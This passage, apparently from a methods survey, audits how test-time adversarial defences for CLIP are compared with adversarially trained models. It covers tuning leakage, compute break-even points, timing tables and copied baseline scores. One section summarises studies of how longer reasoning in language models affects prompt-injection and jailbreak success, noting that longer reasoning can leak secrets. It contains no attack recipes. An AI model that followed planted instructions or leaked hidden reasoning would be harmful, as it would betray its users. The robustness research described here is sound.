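Picking the highest-scoring of several equally good models can inflate a result. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and an experimenter tests each on a different set of 1,000 pictures. The standard deviation of each score is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/1000}$, or about 1.6 points, and the best of the ten scores will on average be about 2.4 points too high, which equals DENT's largest gain. Testing all ten on the same pictures reduces this inflation, because their errors then tend to coincide, but doesn't remove it.

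### ReACT-CLIP's single calibration

TTC's threshold decides only whether to correct a picture. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, also adjust the strength of the correction to each picture. Their defence adds weak noise and then stronger noise to the picture, and measures how far the embedding moves each time. If $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ are the two movements, it computes

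$$r=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma_{\text{corr}}=0.03+0.042\,r$$

Attacked pictures tend to have a larger $r$, because weak noise barely moves their embeddings while stronger noise moves them a lot. The defence averages the embeddings of ten copies of the picture with added noise of strength $\sigma_{\text{corr}}$. It then moves the original embedding towards that average by twice the distance between them.

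The numbers 0.03 and 0.042 come from a calibration on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects:

1. Attack the pictures with ten-step PGD at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.
2. For each budget, compute the average $r$.
3. For each budget, try different noise strengths and keep the one with the highest accuracy after the defence.
4. Fit a straight line through the four resulting points.

Step 3 requires labels, and step 1 requires an assumption about the attack. The method is "training-free" in that it doesn't train CLIP's weights, but the inventory should list the labelled Caltech256 pictures and four attack budgets used to tune it. The tuning sets only two numbers, which a deployer can reuse without collecting any labels, just as they can download TeCoA's weights.

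Averaged over 12 datasets, ReACT-CLIP has 65.38% clean accuracy and between 58% and 61% robust accuracy at all four budgets. That average is not a pure test of transfer because it includes Caltech256, the dataset used for calibration. Under AutoAttack, Malik and colleagues used nine datasets that exclude Caltech256, and robust accuracy stayed between 57.85% and 60.84%, so the calibration also works on other datasets. All these figures come from defence-unaware attacks.

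Three other settings need checking because the paper sweeps them on the same 12 datasets it uses for its main results. One is a threshold of 0.7 on $r$ plus a measure of how much the prediction changes when the picture is slightly altered. This threshold matters little, since moving it between 0.6 and 0.9 changes clean accuracy by 1.6 points and robust accuracy at 1/255 by 4.4. Using more than seven noisy copies also has little effect.

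The distance that the embedding moves matters much more. Malik and colleagues set this factor to 2.0, while Defend-CLIP, a closely related defence with a fixed noise strength, ran at its published value of 1.2. The sweep makes it possible to compare both at 1.2:

| Defence | Factor | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 1.2 | 47.4% | 10.6% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 1.2 | 50.3% | 40.2% |
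| ReACT-CLIP | 2.0 | 58.5% | 59.8% |

At 1/255, the larger factor accounts for about 8 points of ReACT-CLIP's 11-point lead over Defend-CLIP. At 16/255, it accounts for about 20 of the 49 points, and most of the rest probably comes from adjusting the noise to each picture. Malik and colleagues argue that a large factor is safe only because the noise strength suits the picture. Running Defend-CLIP with a factor of 2.0 in the same table would test this directly.

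ImageNet and its four variants are the best check on this tuning, since neither the calibration nor the sweeps used them. On these datasets, ReACT-CLIP reached 41.84% accuracy at an attack strength of 16/255, against 10.38% for the best competing method. At 1/255 it led by 41.34% to 40.50%, and its clean accuracy was almost five points below the best. Its large gains against strong attacks therefore carry over to new data, but its advantage against weak attacks nearly disappears.

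The score used for tuning can also be misleading. Earlier papers on this type of defence attacked every test picture, even those that CLIP already misclassified, so their scores include the same label leak as the ATAC and DBD scores. When Malik and colleagues repeated this procedure, robust accuracy kept rising with the factor and reached 85.3% at 16/255, although CLIP's clean accuracy was only 66.5%. Anyone tuning the factor on that score would pick the largest value tried. Malik and colleagues therefore attacked only pictures that CLIP classified correctly, and re-tested the rival defences in the same way.

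### Choosing settings without labels

A deployer with no labels needs a substitute for accuracy when choosing settings. Confidence is a poor one for a method like Tent, which is designed to increase it. A model that answers "dog" to every picture with complete certainty has zero entropy, so choosing the setting with the lowest entropy could select the worst model. Agreement between predictions for altered copies of a picture has the same weakness, because this model gives the same answer for every copy.

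In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) re-ranked adaptation methods after choosing their settings without test labels, and some recent methods fell behind older ones. Label-free criteria worked reasonably well in many cases, but the only criteria that worked consistently used some supervision, either from a few labelled test images or from the original training data. TTAB had found that a setting that looks good early in the stream may turn out badly later, because each update changes the model that receives the next batch.

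For defences against attacks, CLIP's own predictions could replace the labels. The experimenter would record CLIP's prediction for each clean, unlabelled picture, attack the picture to change that prediction, and choose the setting that most often restores it. The score would also need to include clean pictures, or the procedure would favour corrections that are too strong. Calibrating ReACT-CLIP this way and comparing the resulting coefficients with 0.03 and 0.042 would show how much the Caltech256 labels contributed.

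When comparing several methods, an experimenter should give each the same tuning data and a similar number of attempts. For example, they could choose TTC's threshold and TeCoA's learning rate on the held-out tenth of Tiny-ImageNet, using a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the setting with the highest robust accuracy among those that lower clean accuracy by at most five points. If no TeCoA setting meets the rule, they should report that in the table. To also show how well each method can do with its best settings, they can choose the settings on the test labels, provided those scores appear in a separate column marked as tuned on the test data.

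## Accounting for training and inference cost

A training-time defence requires extra computation once, while a test-time defence requires it for every image, so which uses less in total depends mostly on how many images the system will classify.

### The break-even number

If a method costs $T$ to prepare and $c$ to run on one picture, its total cost for $n$ pictures is

$$C(n)=T+nc$$

A convenient unit is the GPU-second, one second of work by one GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs neural networks. Setting the two totals equal and solving for $n$ gives the break-even number:

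$$n^*=\frac{T_{\text{train}}-T_{\text{test}}}{c_{\text{test}}-c_{\text{train}}}$$

The break-even number of pictures, $n^*$, is the trained model's extra training compute divided by the test-time defence's extra compute per picture. The test-time defence uses less total compute only when it processes fewer than $n^*$ pictures.

Suppose fine-tuning takes 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 GPU-seconds, and a test-time defence needs no preparation but adds 0.1 GPU-seconds per picture. The two use equal computing time at 360,000/0.1 = 3.6 million pictures. A museum with 50,000 photographs to sort would save computing time with the test-time defence. A photo service that receives a million uploads a day would pass 3.6 million on the fourth day, after which fine-tuning would have used less.

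The amount of training compute to count depends on whether the deployer trains the model. A deployer who downloads a robust checkpoint does no training, so the trained model uses less compute than the test-time method from the first image. A deployer who trains the model has to count the trial runs as well. Trying ten learning rates at 100 GPU-hours each moves the break-even point to 36 million images.

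The formula also assumes that both methods work equally well, but a small difference in accuracy can matter more than the cost of computation. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, fine-tuning costs $200 and the test-time defence costs about 0.006 cents per picture. If each misclassified picture costs the deployer one cent, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.01 cents per picture, which is more than the defence's computation costs. Latency has to be considered separately, because a driving system that must react within a tenth of a second can't use a defence that takes several seconds, even if it handles few pictures.

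### Time per picture

Croce and colleagues timed each of their nine test-time defences against its base model. The slowest took 518 times as long and the fastest, SODEF, twice as long. A forward pass computes a network's output and a backward pass computes a gradient, so the number of passes gives a second measure of the work:

| Defence | Work per picture | Time relative to base model |
|---|---|---|
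| Anti-adversary | 2 gradient steps | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 10 forward and 10 backward passes of a second network | 40× |
| Hedge Defense | 21 forward and 20 backward passes | 46× |
| Closed-loop control | 5 forward and 4 backward passes | 59× |
| ADP | 10 classifier and 200 purifier passes | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification (Shi) | 111 forward and 110 backward passes | 518× |

Closed-loop control makes fewer than a quarter as many passes as Hedge Defense but increases inference time by a larger multiple. Its base model is a very small network, so the work outside the passes probably takes up most of the time. Croce and colleagues warn that architecture, hardware and code quality all affect these figures. A multiple measured on one classifier is therefore a poor guide to the slowdown on another.

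Calculating the break-even number of images from a slowdown multiple also requires the base model's inference time. If that is one millisecond per image, 100 GPU-hours of training equal the extra inference time on 360 million images for a defence that takes twice as long, and on about 700,000 for one that takes 518 times as long. But five of the nine defences ran on adversarially trained classifiers, so they require both adversarial training and extra inference compute. They have no break-even point against their own base models, which always use less compute and, in these tests, were at least as robust.

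Recent defences for CLIP vary just as widely. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) timed several on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The paper's own defence, MAC, makes one altered copy of the picture and runs a counterattack like TTC's on both versions. It sets the strength of each counterattack according to how far the embedding moves under a further alteration, then averages the two results. MTA, also in the table, combines the embeddings of up to 127 altered copies without tuning anything. The last column assumes 100 GPU-hours of fine-tuning on the same kind of GPU. Robust accuracy is measured against 100-step PGD at 4/255, computed on plain CLIP.

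| Method | Seconds per picture | Extra seconds | Robust accuracy | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.06 | | 0.0% | |
| TTC | 0.08 | 0.02 | 6.8% | 18 million |
| MAC | 0.14 | 0.08 | 45.2% | 4.5 million |
| MTA | 6.68 | 6.62 | 25.8% | 54,000 |
| R-TPT | 6.73 | 6.67 | 37.5% | 54,000 |

TTC's break-even point is very uncertain because the times are reported to only two decimals. The extra time could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03 seconds, which puts the break-even point between 12 and 36 million images. The 0.06 seconds for plain CLIP is surprisingly long for a small network on an A100, so it probably includes loading and preparing the image. Such fixed work cancels out when we subtract one time from another, but it distorts ratios. This would explain why TTC appears to take only a third longer than CLIP, although it makes several times as many passes.

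Much of R-TPT's and MTA's disadvantage comes from processing one image at a time, while TTC and MAC process 128 together. A service that receives single images would lose the benefit of batching, so it should time every method with a batch size of one. Kim and Um also report 3.57 seconds and 8.87 GB of memory for TAPT, but they ran it on ViT-B/16, the only version of CLIP for which TAPT's stored statistics exist. They ran the other methods on ViT-B/32, which needs less compute, so TAPT's time is not directly comparable with the others.

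MAC seems to offer the best trade-off between accuracy and time here, with the highest robust accuracy for 0.08 extra seconds. However, when Kim and Um attacked the whole defence, its robust accuracy dropped to 17.5%. A deployer who expects attackers to know about the defence should use that figure to decide whether the extra time is worthwhile.

In *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, Brahma and Biswas timed three defences on an RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer GPU. AOM, which adds noise and shifts the embedding without computing gradients, took 0.040 seconds per picture. TTC took 0.100 and their own Defend-CLIP took 0.102. They give no time for undefended CLIP, so the time each defence adds is unknown, but it must be less than the total. Defend-CLIP would therefore have to process more than 3.5 million pictures, and AOM more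 than 9 million, before the added time equalled 100 hours of training on the same GPU.

### What the training costs

Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps runs $K+1$ forward and backward passes per image, where ordinary training runs one of each. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it takes about eight times as much compute.

Adversarial training on ImageNet used to require a lot of hardware. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) compared its purifier, a separate network that cleans each image before classification, with an earlier form of adversarial training for ResNet-152. The adversarial training took 128 GPUs for 52 hours (6,656 GPU-hours), while training the purifier took 4 GPUs for 28 hours (112 GPU-hours).

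Training the purifier takes 59 times fewer GPU-hours than adversarial training, but the purifier also uses compute at inference because it has to process every picture. If it added 0.01 GPU-seconds per picture, the 6,544 GPU-hours saved would be used up after about 2.4 billion pictures, which few deployers would reach. The purifier can also protect several models without retraining, so they share its training compute. Part of the saving comes from the data, since Naseer and colleagues trained the purifier on 25,000 unlabelled pictures, while the adversarial training used 1.3 million labelled ones.

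Fine-tuning CLIP takes far less compute than training a robust ImageNet network from scratch. Without published GPU-hours, a reader can estimate the compute by counting forward and backward passes. TeCoA's original recipe takes two attack steps and one weight update per image, which makes three forward and three backward passes. Ten epochs on the 90,000 Tiny-ImageNet images that Xing and colleagues used therefore take 5.4 million passes. TTC with two steps adds about four forward and two backward passes for each image it counterattacks, so its added compute would match that of fine-tuning after roughly 900,000 such images.

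The estimate changes with the recipe:

| Fine-tuning recipe | Passes for training | Break-even, TTC with 2 steps | Break-even, TTC with 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attack steps, 10 epochs, 90,000 pictures | 5.4 million | 0.9 million | 0.45 million |
| 10 attack steps, 2 epochs, all of ImageNet | 56 million | 9.4 million | 4.7 million |

These figures assume that every pass takes the same amount of compute and that TTC counterattacks every picture. If the code skips the counterattack for pictures that pass the stability check, a service with mostly clean pictures would break even much later. The last column uses TTC's setting for stronger attacks. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises TTC for requiring this adjustment by hand. A table that reports TTC's robust accuracy with five steps should also report its time with five steps.

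AdvXL, which scaled up adversarial training for ImageNet, is at the high end of training compute. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) reports that AdvXL's best model has about a billion weights, was trained on about five billion examples, and reaches 71% robust accuracy at 4/255. Even a test-time defence that used as much compute per image as AdvXL's training used per example would match the training total only after about five billion images. Training such a model would therefore be a poor use of compute for most single deployers, though a public checkpoint spreads the training compute across all its users.

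### Giving the trained model the same inference time

A test-time defence may do better than a trained model only because it computes for longer. An experimenter can check this by giving the trained model the same computing time per image, either by using a larger network or by averaging its predictions over altered copies of the image.

ET3 takes one or two gradient steps per image, which raises the number of passes from one to between three and five. A pass through ViT-B/16 takes roughly four times as much compute as a pass through ViT-B/32, because ViT-B/16 cuts an image into 196 patches instead of 49 and has about the same number of weights. A fine-tuned ViT-B/16 without ET3 is therefore a suitable comparison for a fine-tuned ViT-B/32 with it, since the two use similar amounts of compute at inference.

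ViT-L/14 would be too large for a fair comparison with ViT-B/32 plus ET3. It has 256 patches and about three and a half times as many weights as ViT-B/32, so each pass takes about 18 times as much compute. In Mirza's tests, TeCoA on ViT-L/14 alone was slightly more robust than TeCoA on ViT-B/32 with ET3, but the larger network used several times more inference time, so this does not show that it uses that time better. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 also takes more compute, which belongs in $T$.

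Averaging over altered copies of a picture requires no new training, but experimenters often apply it only to the undefended model. Brahma and Biswas report results over 15 datasets under CW, another gradient attack, at 1/255. Averaging raised plain CLIP's accuracy from 3.70% to 34.15%, above TeCoA's 29.71% and PMG-AFT's 30.97%, but these two fine-tuned models classified each picture only once. The table doesn't include TeCoA and PMG-AFT with the same averaging. Their gains might be small, as they were when Xing and colleagues added TTC to these models, but without those results we can't tell whether fine-tuning or averaging is the better use of compute.

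The averaging baseline should take as much time as the defence, which may require many more copies of the image than the defence uses. Kim and Um found that combining several copies without the counterattack gave little benefit. MAC uses two copies by default, but with four counterattack steps on each it makes about 22 passes. A baseline given the same time could therefore average about 22 copies. Plain averaging worked well for Li and colleagues with a larger set of copies, so a two-copy baseline probably underrates it.

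The same question arises when averaging is one part of a defence. Deng and colleagues finish their defence by averaging over altered copies. A reader would need results for TTC with the same averaging, or for their new noise scheme without it, to see what the scheme adds to TTC.

### Slow defences and weak attacks

Slow inference also makes a defence harder to test, because a defence-aware attack has to run the defence at every step. The cost of attacking one picture is roughly

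$$\text{attack steps}\times\text{random runs per step}\times\text{time for one run of the defence}$$

plus the cost of the gradients. When Croce and colleagues attacked ADP, the 2,000 runs of the defence for a single picture cost as much as classifying 352,000 pictures without it.

At the speeds Kim and Um measured, running the defence for 100 attack steps on 1,000 images would take about 2 GPU-hours for TTC and 187 for R-TPT, not counting gradients or repeated random runs. With only 24 GPU-hours, an evaluator could attack R-TPT for about 13 steps on all 1,000 images or for 100 steps on 128 of them.

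Using a smaller sample is better than shortening the attack. With 128 pictures and robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 4.4 points, but the evaluator can report this figure, and the sampling error can go in either direction. Cutting the attack to 13 steps can only make the defence look more robust, by an unknown amount. An evaluator can check whether an attack was long enough by plotting robust accuracy against the number of steps. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the defence's true robustness is probably lower than the measured value.

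Shortcuts can also reduce the computation an evaluation needs. Croce and colleagues attacked a version of Hedge Defense with 5 internal steps instead of 20, which cut the computation per run by a factor of about four, and the resulting images still fooled the full defence. They also reduced the batch size of Mao and co-authors' defence from 512 to 50 to fit the test on one GPU. They note that this may weaken the defence, so they checked that the earlier transfer attacks gave nearly the same scores as before.

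A slow defence also slows real attacks, which deters attackers who want to alter millions of pictures. But an attacker may need only one successful picture and can spend days on it, while an evaluator needs hundreds to measure accuracy. Attackers can also use the same shortcuts as evaluators, so the protection is weaker than the running time suggests.

### Reasoning time in language models

Language models raise the same question of cost, because many of them can reason for longer before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this made two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. With more reasoning, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, including attacks that hid instructions in a web page. It did not fall reliably for harmful requests where the rules were ambiguous. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at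 the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. The experiments involved no adversarial training, so they don't show whether the same computing time would have achieved more in training.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models, with between 100 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of the planted instructions at the shortest setting and 75% at the longest. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed. Longer reasoning was itself more likely to contain secrets or unsafe text, so the benefit partly depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. The study included some models with extra safety fine-tuning, but did not compare fine-tuning and longer reasoning using equal compute. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that inference computation adds more robustness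 to models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. In contrast, TTC and ET3 produced the largest gains on the undefended CLIP model, but those gains were against attacks that ignored the defence.

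## Reading and writing a comparison table

Labels, checkpoints, attacks, tuning and computing time all affect the scores in a robustness table, but most published tables list little more than each method's name, its type and two accuracies. Readers have to look for the rest in the text, the supplement or sometimes another paper.

### How ten recent papers include trained models

Ten papers from 2025 and 2026 on test-time defences for CLIP give a fair picture of current practice. Nine of the defences are familiar by now: TTC, R-TPT, TTP, ATAC, CSR, DBD, ET3, TAME and MAC. The tenth is A-TPT, which Hai, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*, developed from R-TPT. Seven of the papers include trained models in the following ways:

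| Paper | CLIP version | Trained models | Test budget | Attack on trained models uses | Attack on the test-time defence uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues (TTC) | ViT-B/32 | retrained on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 and 4/255 | 1/255, 4/255 | their own weights | plain CLIP |
| Kim and Um (MAC), supplement | ViT-B/32 | scores copied from Xing and colleagues | 4/255 | their own weights | plain CLIP |
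| Sheng and colleagues (R-TPT), supplement | ResNet50, ViT-B/32 | robust checkpoints, training data not stated | 1/255, 4/255 | probably plain CLIP | plain CLIP |
| Hai and colleagues (A-TPT) | ViT-B/32 | scores identical to those in the R-TPT paper | 4/255 | probably plain CLIP | plain CLIP |
| Nie and colleagues (CSR) | three ViT versions | fine-tuned on ImageNet | 1/255, 4/255 | probably plain CLIP | probably plain CLIP |
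| Liu and colleagues (DBD) | ResNet50, ViT-B/16 | TeCoA fine-tuned on ImageNet | 1/255, 4/255 | apparently their own weights | plain CLIP; separately, DBD itself |
| Mirza and co-authors (ET3) | several, including ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 | robust checkpoints, also used as base models | 4/255 | their own weights | the checkpoint without ET3 |

TeCoA's robust accuracy can therefore come from two very different attacks, depending on the paper.

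Xing and colleagues put test-time and training-time defences in separate blocks and call the fine-tuned models a reference. Accordingly, their column of gains compares TTC only with plain CLIP. Their fine-tuned models, like those in Su and Balogh's paper on ATAC, were tuned on Tiny-ImageNet. The ET3 paper uses existing checkpoints, which are closer to what a deployer would use.

Some papers combine the two kinds of method. Sheng and colleagues ran R-TPT on a TeCoA checkpoint, which raised robust accuracy from 13.1% to 21.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 33.4% to 30.9%. They also tested plain averaging over the altered copies, which reached 19.8% robust accuracy and so accounts for 6.7 of the 8.6 points gained. TAME starts from adversarially tuned prompts and lists them as a baseline.

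Other tables contain no trained models, including Li and colleagues' comparison for TTP and the main tables for R-TPT, MAC and A-TPT. Sheng and colleagues explain that they wanted baselines with the same resources as their method. That is a good reason if the table is meant to show what the method adds, but a deployer who has labels or robust weights can't use the table to compare the method with a trained model.

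### MAC and its inherited baselines

Kim and Um compare MAC with trained models only in their supplement, on five datasets under ten-step PGD at 4/255. These are the averages for the models fine-tuned at 4/255 and for the two counterattack defences:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 47.77% | 12.95% |
| PMG-AFT | 50.79% | 15.14% |
| FARE | 57.75% | 6.53% |
| TTC | 64.39% | 23.93% |
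| MAC | 66.55% | 36.83% |

Kim and Um say they took all the scores except MAC's from the supplement of the TTC paper. Their table supports this, since all 20 clean accuracies on these datasets for the four models that Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images or at 1/255 are identical in the two papers. The trained baselines are therefore the Tiny-ImageNet models. The MAC table's caption explains the training budgets but does not mention Tiny-ImageNet, so a reader who knows that FARE's developers used ImageNet could easily assume this FARE model is theirs.

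Copying scores is legitimate, and Kim and Um are open about it. But it means the two papers share a single measurement of TeCoA, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result. If the Tiny-ImageNet recipe makes TeCoA look worse than it is, it does so equally in both papers.

A copied row also reflects the settings of the original experiment. TTC's 23.93% was obtained with five counterattack steps, its setting for attacks at 4/255. Kim and Um ran TTC's released code with its default settings for their own experiments, and it averaged only 6.8% on ten other datasets under 100-step PGD. The datasets and the number of attack steps differ, and the number of counterattack steps may also differ, so a reader can't treat the two scores as results for the same system without checking that number.

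The attack is the larger problem, because it used the fine-tuned models' own weights but, for MAC, only those of plain CLIP. When Kim and Um attacked the whole of MAC on the ten other datasets, its robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 17.5%, or 39% of its original value. If it kept the same share on these five datasets, its robust accuracy would be about 14%, slightly below PMG-AFT's 15.14%. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that MAC's entire 21.7-point lead over PMG-AFT could come from the difference in attacks. MAC's advantage of almost 16 points in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack.

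Another table in the MAC paper has a column for this defence-aware attack, in which R-TPT scores 36.2% and MAC 17.5%. The attack was designed to defeat MAC, so R-TPT was tested on images optimised against a different defence, and its higher score doesn't show that it is more robust. A fair version of the column would use a separate attack for each row, designed against that row's defence.

### R-TPT against trained models

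In their supplement, Sheng and colleagues compare R-TPT with trained models on eight datasets. They use seven steps of PGD at 1/255 for ResNet50 and 100 steps at 4/255 for ViT-B/32.

| Method | ResNet50, clean | ResNet50, robust | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 37.1% | 37.0% | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| FARE | | | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| APT | 11.4% | 2.6% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| APT on TeCoA weights | 46.5% | 46.4% | 40.2% | 38.9% |
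| R-TPT | 53.7% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 36.6% |

Sheng and colleagues call R-TPT competitive with the trained models and much better on clean images, which is a fair summary of the scores. On ResNet50, R-TPT is 0.6 points less robust than the most robust trained model, but its clean accuracy is 7.2 points higher. On ViT-B/32, it is 3.7 points less robust, but its clean accuracy is 14.9 points higher.

TeCoA's 32.2% robust accuracy on ViT-B/32 conflicts with the 13.1% in the experiment that combined TeCoA with R-TPT. Both experiments used a budget of 4/255, and TeCoA's clean accuracy on each of the eight datasets is the same in both, so they almost certainly used the same checkpoint. Its robust accuracy on pet photographs is 15.8% in one table and 63.7% in the other.

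The most likely explanation is that the 13.1% comes from attacking TeCoA's own weights and the 32.2% from attacking plain CLIP. In discussing the lower figure, Sheng and colleagues note that adversarial examples generated using robust models are more difficult, which implies that they attacked the robust model itself. The higher figures also appear to come from transferred attacks, because every row with a fine-tuned image encoder keeps at least 95% of its clean accuracy, while APT alone, which uses CLIP's original encoder, loses most of its accuracy.

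If this is right, the comparison is consistent, because R-TPT and the trained models all face images optimised against plain CLIP. The table shows which defence does better if the attacker knows neither the fine-tuned weights nor R-TPT. Replacing TeCoA's 32.2% with 13.1% while leaving R-TPT at 36.6% would make the comparison less fair, since only TeCoA would then face an attack on its own weights.

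Sheng and colleagues also compare computing time on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. Tuning APT on TeCoA weights took 208 seconds, excluding TeCoA's own fine-tuning, and used four labelled images per class. R-TPT took 0.58 seconds per image, so it would reach 208 seconds after about 360 images and take about 37 minutes for the full test set of 3,783. Robust accuracy was 39.4% for APT and 41.0% for R-TPT.

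### Auditing the A-TPT table

A-TPT makes 64 altered copies of each image, as R-TPT does, but tries not to destroy small details that distinguish similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. It estimates which parts of the image matter most to CLIP's prediction and alters those parts differently from the rest. It then tunes the prompt in one gradient step, using the most confident tenth of the copies, and combines the predictions for those copies with the weights

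$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\mathrm{TV}_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathrm{TV}_j}}$$

For each copy, A-TPT maps how much CLIP attends to each part of the image. $\mathrm{TV}_i$ adds up the differences between neighbouring parts of this map. A scattered map has a large $\mathrm{TV}_i$, so its copy gets little weight.

Hai and colleagues compare A-TPT with four trained methods in a table with columns for stage ("training time" or "test time"), clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy. TeCoA has 33.4% accuracy on clean images and 32.2% on attacked images, FARE has 42.2% and 40.3%, and A-TPT has 58.6% and 40.3%. Hai and colleagues conclude that A-TPT has the best accuracy on both kinds of image.

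The scores for the trained methods appear to come from the R-TPT paper by Sheng and colleagues, though Hai and colleagues do not name a source. For TeCoA, FARE and APT on TeCoA weights, all 48 clean and robust accuracies on individual datasets match between the two papers. The R-TPT table labels the checkpoints with their training budget, which Hai and colleagues' table omits. In both papers, the row for PAFT, another adversarial fine-tuning method, has no results for individual datasets.

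The copied rows also repeat the R-TPT paper's error on aircraft photographs. Hai and colleagues correct the figures for the test-time methods, such as 9.2% instead of 19.1% for R-TPT, but the three trained rows still have the clean values. Leaving out the aircraft dataset changes little: FARE averages 44.7% and A-TPT 44.6% on the other seven datasets.

A-TPT uses some data that its description leaves out. Hai and colleagues say it requires no training knowledge, but they chose three of its settings by a search on ImageNet's validation set, presumably using the labels. The listed values also seem to contradict the method. Under the formula for mixing images, these values put 80% of the heavily altered version into the important regions and only 20% into the rest. Anyone rebuilding A-TPT should check the released code.

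The comparison below includes the missing information. All robust accuracies are against 100-step PGD at 4/255 on ViT-B/32, averaged over eight datasets.

| System | Images and labels since CLIP's pre-training | Training budget | Clean | Robust, attack on plain CLIP | Robust, attack on the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | none | 57.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAFT | not stated | not stated | 54.9% | 27.5%, attacked model not stated | not stated |
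| TeCoA | labelled images, dataset not stated | 4/255 | 33.4% | 32.2% (probable attack) | 13.1% (probable attack) |
| APT on TeCoA weights | TeCoA's, plus labelled images for the prompts | 4/255 | 40.2% | 38.9% (probable attack) | not reported |
| FARE | unlabelled images, dataset not stated | 4/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% (probable attack) | not reported |
| R-TPT | none | none | 57.1% | 35.3% | not reported |
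| A-TPT | ImageNet validation set, for three settings | none | 58.6% | 40.3% | not reported |

The best-supported conclusion is that A-TPT classifies far more clean images correctly than the trained checkpoints do. It leads FARE by 16.4 points, and this lead doesn't depend on the choice of attack. The table also supports a tie between A-TPT and FARE against an attacker who has only plain CLIP. FARE's average, calculated from the individual datasets, is 0.04 points higher, and each method wins on four datasets. Hai and colleagues' claim that A-TPT has the best robustness therefore doesn't hold even on their own figures.

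The table also can't show how A-TPT compares with adversarial training when the attacker knows the deployed system. TeCoA's score probably drops from 32.2% to 13.1% in that case, and A-TPT's could fall too, perhaps further. Nor does the table support the idea that labels are useless, because FARE, the strongest trained baseline, doesn't use them.

Comparing A-TPT with R-TPT is more informative than comparing it with the trained models, because A-TPT and R-TPT start from the same CLIP model and use mostly the same resources. A-TPT leads R-TPT by 5.0 points in robust accuracy on ViT-B/32, but this lead takes extra time to achieve. On ViT-B/16, A-TPT takes 2.71 seconds per image with 64 copies. Using 16 copies reduces this to 0.53 seconds and lowers robust accuracy on pet photographs only from 70.5% to 69.8%.

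Two other tables in the A-TPT paper need the same care. On ImageNet and its variants, the scores for R-TPT and the other baselines are identical to those reported by Sheng and colleagues, who used seven attack steps, but Hai and colleagues report one step for ResNet50. If A-TPT faced one step and the baselines seven, its average lead of 0.4 points over R-TPT is not evidence that it is more robust.

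The second table covers three other attacks and lists the model as ViT-B/32. Its R-TPT scores again match those in the earlier paper, where they were almost certainly for ResNet50. On flower photographs, for instance, R-TPT scores 51.6% under the CW attack. Under PGD on the same dataset, it scores 51.9% with ResNet50 but 37.6% with ViT-B/32.

Two papers can report identical numbers without one copying the other. On ViT-L/14, Kim and Um's scores for R-TPT also match those of Sheng and colleagues in every column except robust aircraft accuracy, where Kim and Um report 17.2% and Sheng and colleagues report 31.7%. Kim and Um say that they ran the released code, which could produce the same results if it used the same random numbers. Either way, their lower aircraft score is further evidence that the original column was wrong.

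### A reporting template

A good table has one row for each deployable system, so "CLIP with MAC" and "FARE with MAC" get separate rows, as do two TeCoA checkpoints with different training budgets. The example below uses Kim and Um's results on ten datasets and adds two rows for a FARE checkpoint fine-tuned on ImageNet, which they did not test. "To run" marks the experiments that would complete the comparison.

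| System | Starting weights | Images and labels used since | Other networks or stored values | Budget built in | Data behind the settings | Preparation | Seconds per image | Clean | Robust, attack on plain CLIP | Robust, attack on whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-B/32 | none | none | none | none | none | 0.06 | 58.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with MAC | ViT-B/32 | none | threshold of 0.7 | counterattack of 8/255 | swept on the ten test datasets | none | 0.14 | 58.7% | 45.2% | 17.5% |
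| FARE | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, no labels | none | 4/255 | as published | GPU-hours, or "downloaded" | to run | to run | to run | to run |
| FARE with MAC | FARE checkpoint | as for FARE | MAC's threshold | 4/255 and 8/255 | state separately for FARE and MAC | as for FARE | to run | to run | to run | to run |

The last two rows complete the four combinations of base model and defence. If the table is too wide for the page, authors can split it into one table for resources and one for scores, as long as both use the same row names and order.

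The caption should give the attack, its budget, its number of steps and restarts, and the number of test images. It should also identify every copied score and its source. Results for individual datasets belong in a supplement, because the averages show neither the aircraft error nor the even split between FARE and A-TPT. An experiment that nobody has run should appear as an empty cell or "not tested", since leaving out the column hides the gap.

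### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can do most of these checks with only the paper and its supplement:

1. **Identify the weights.** Each row needs a CLIP version, the source of any checkpoint, its training data and its training budget.
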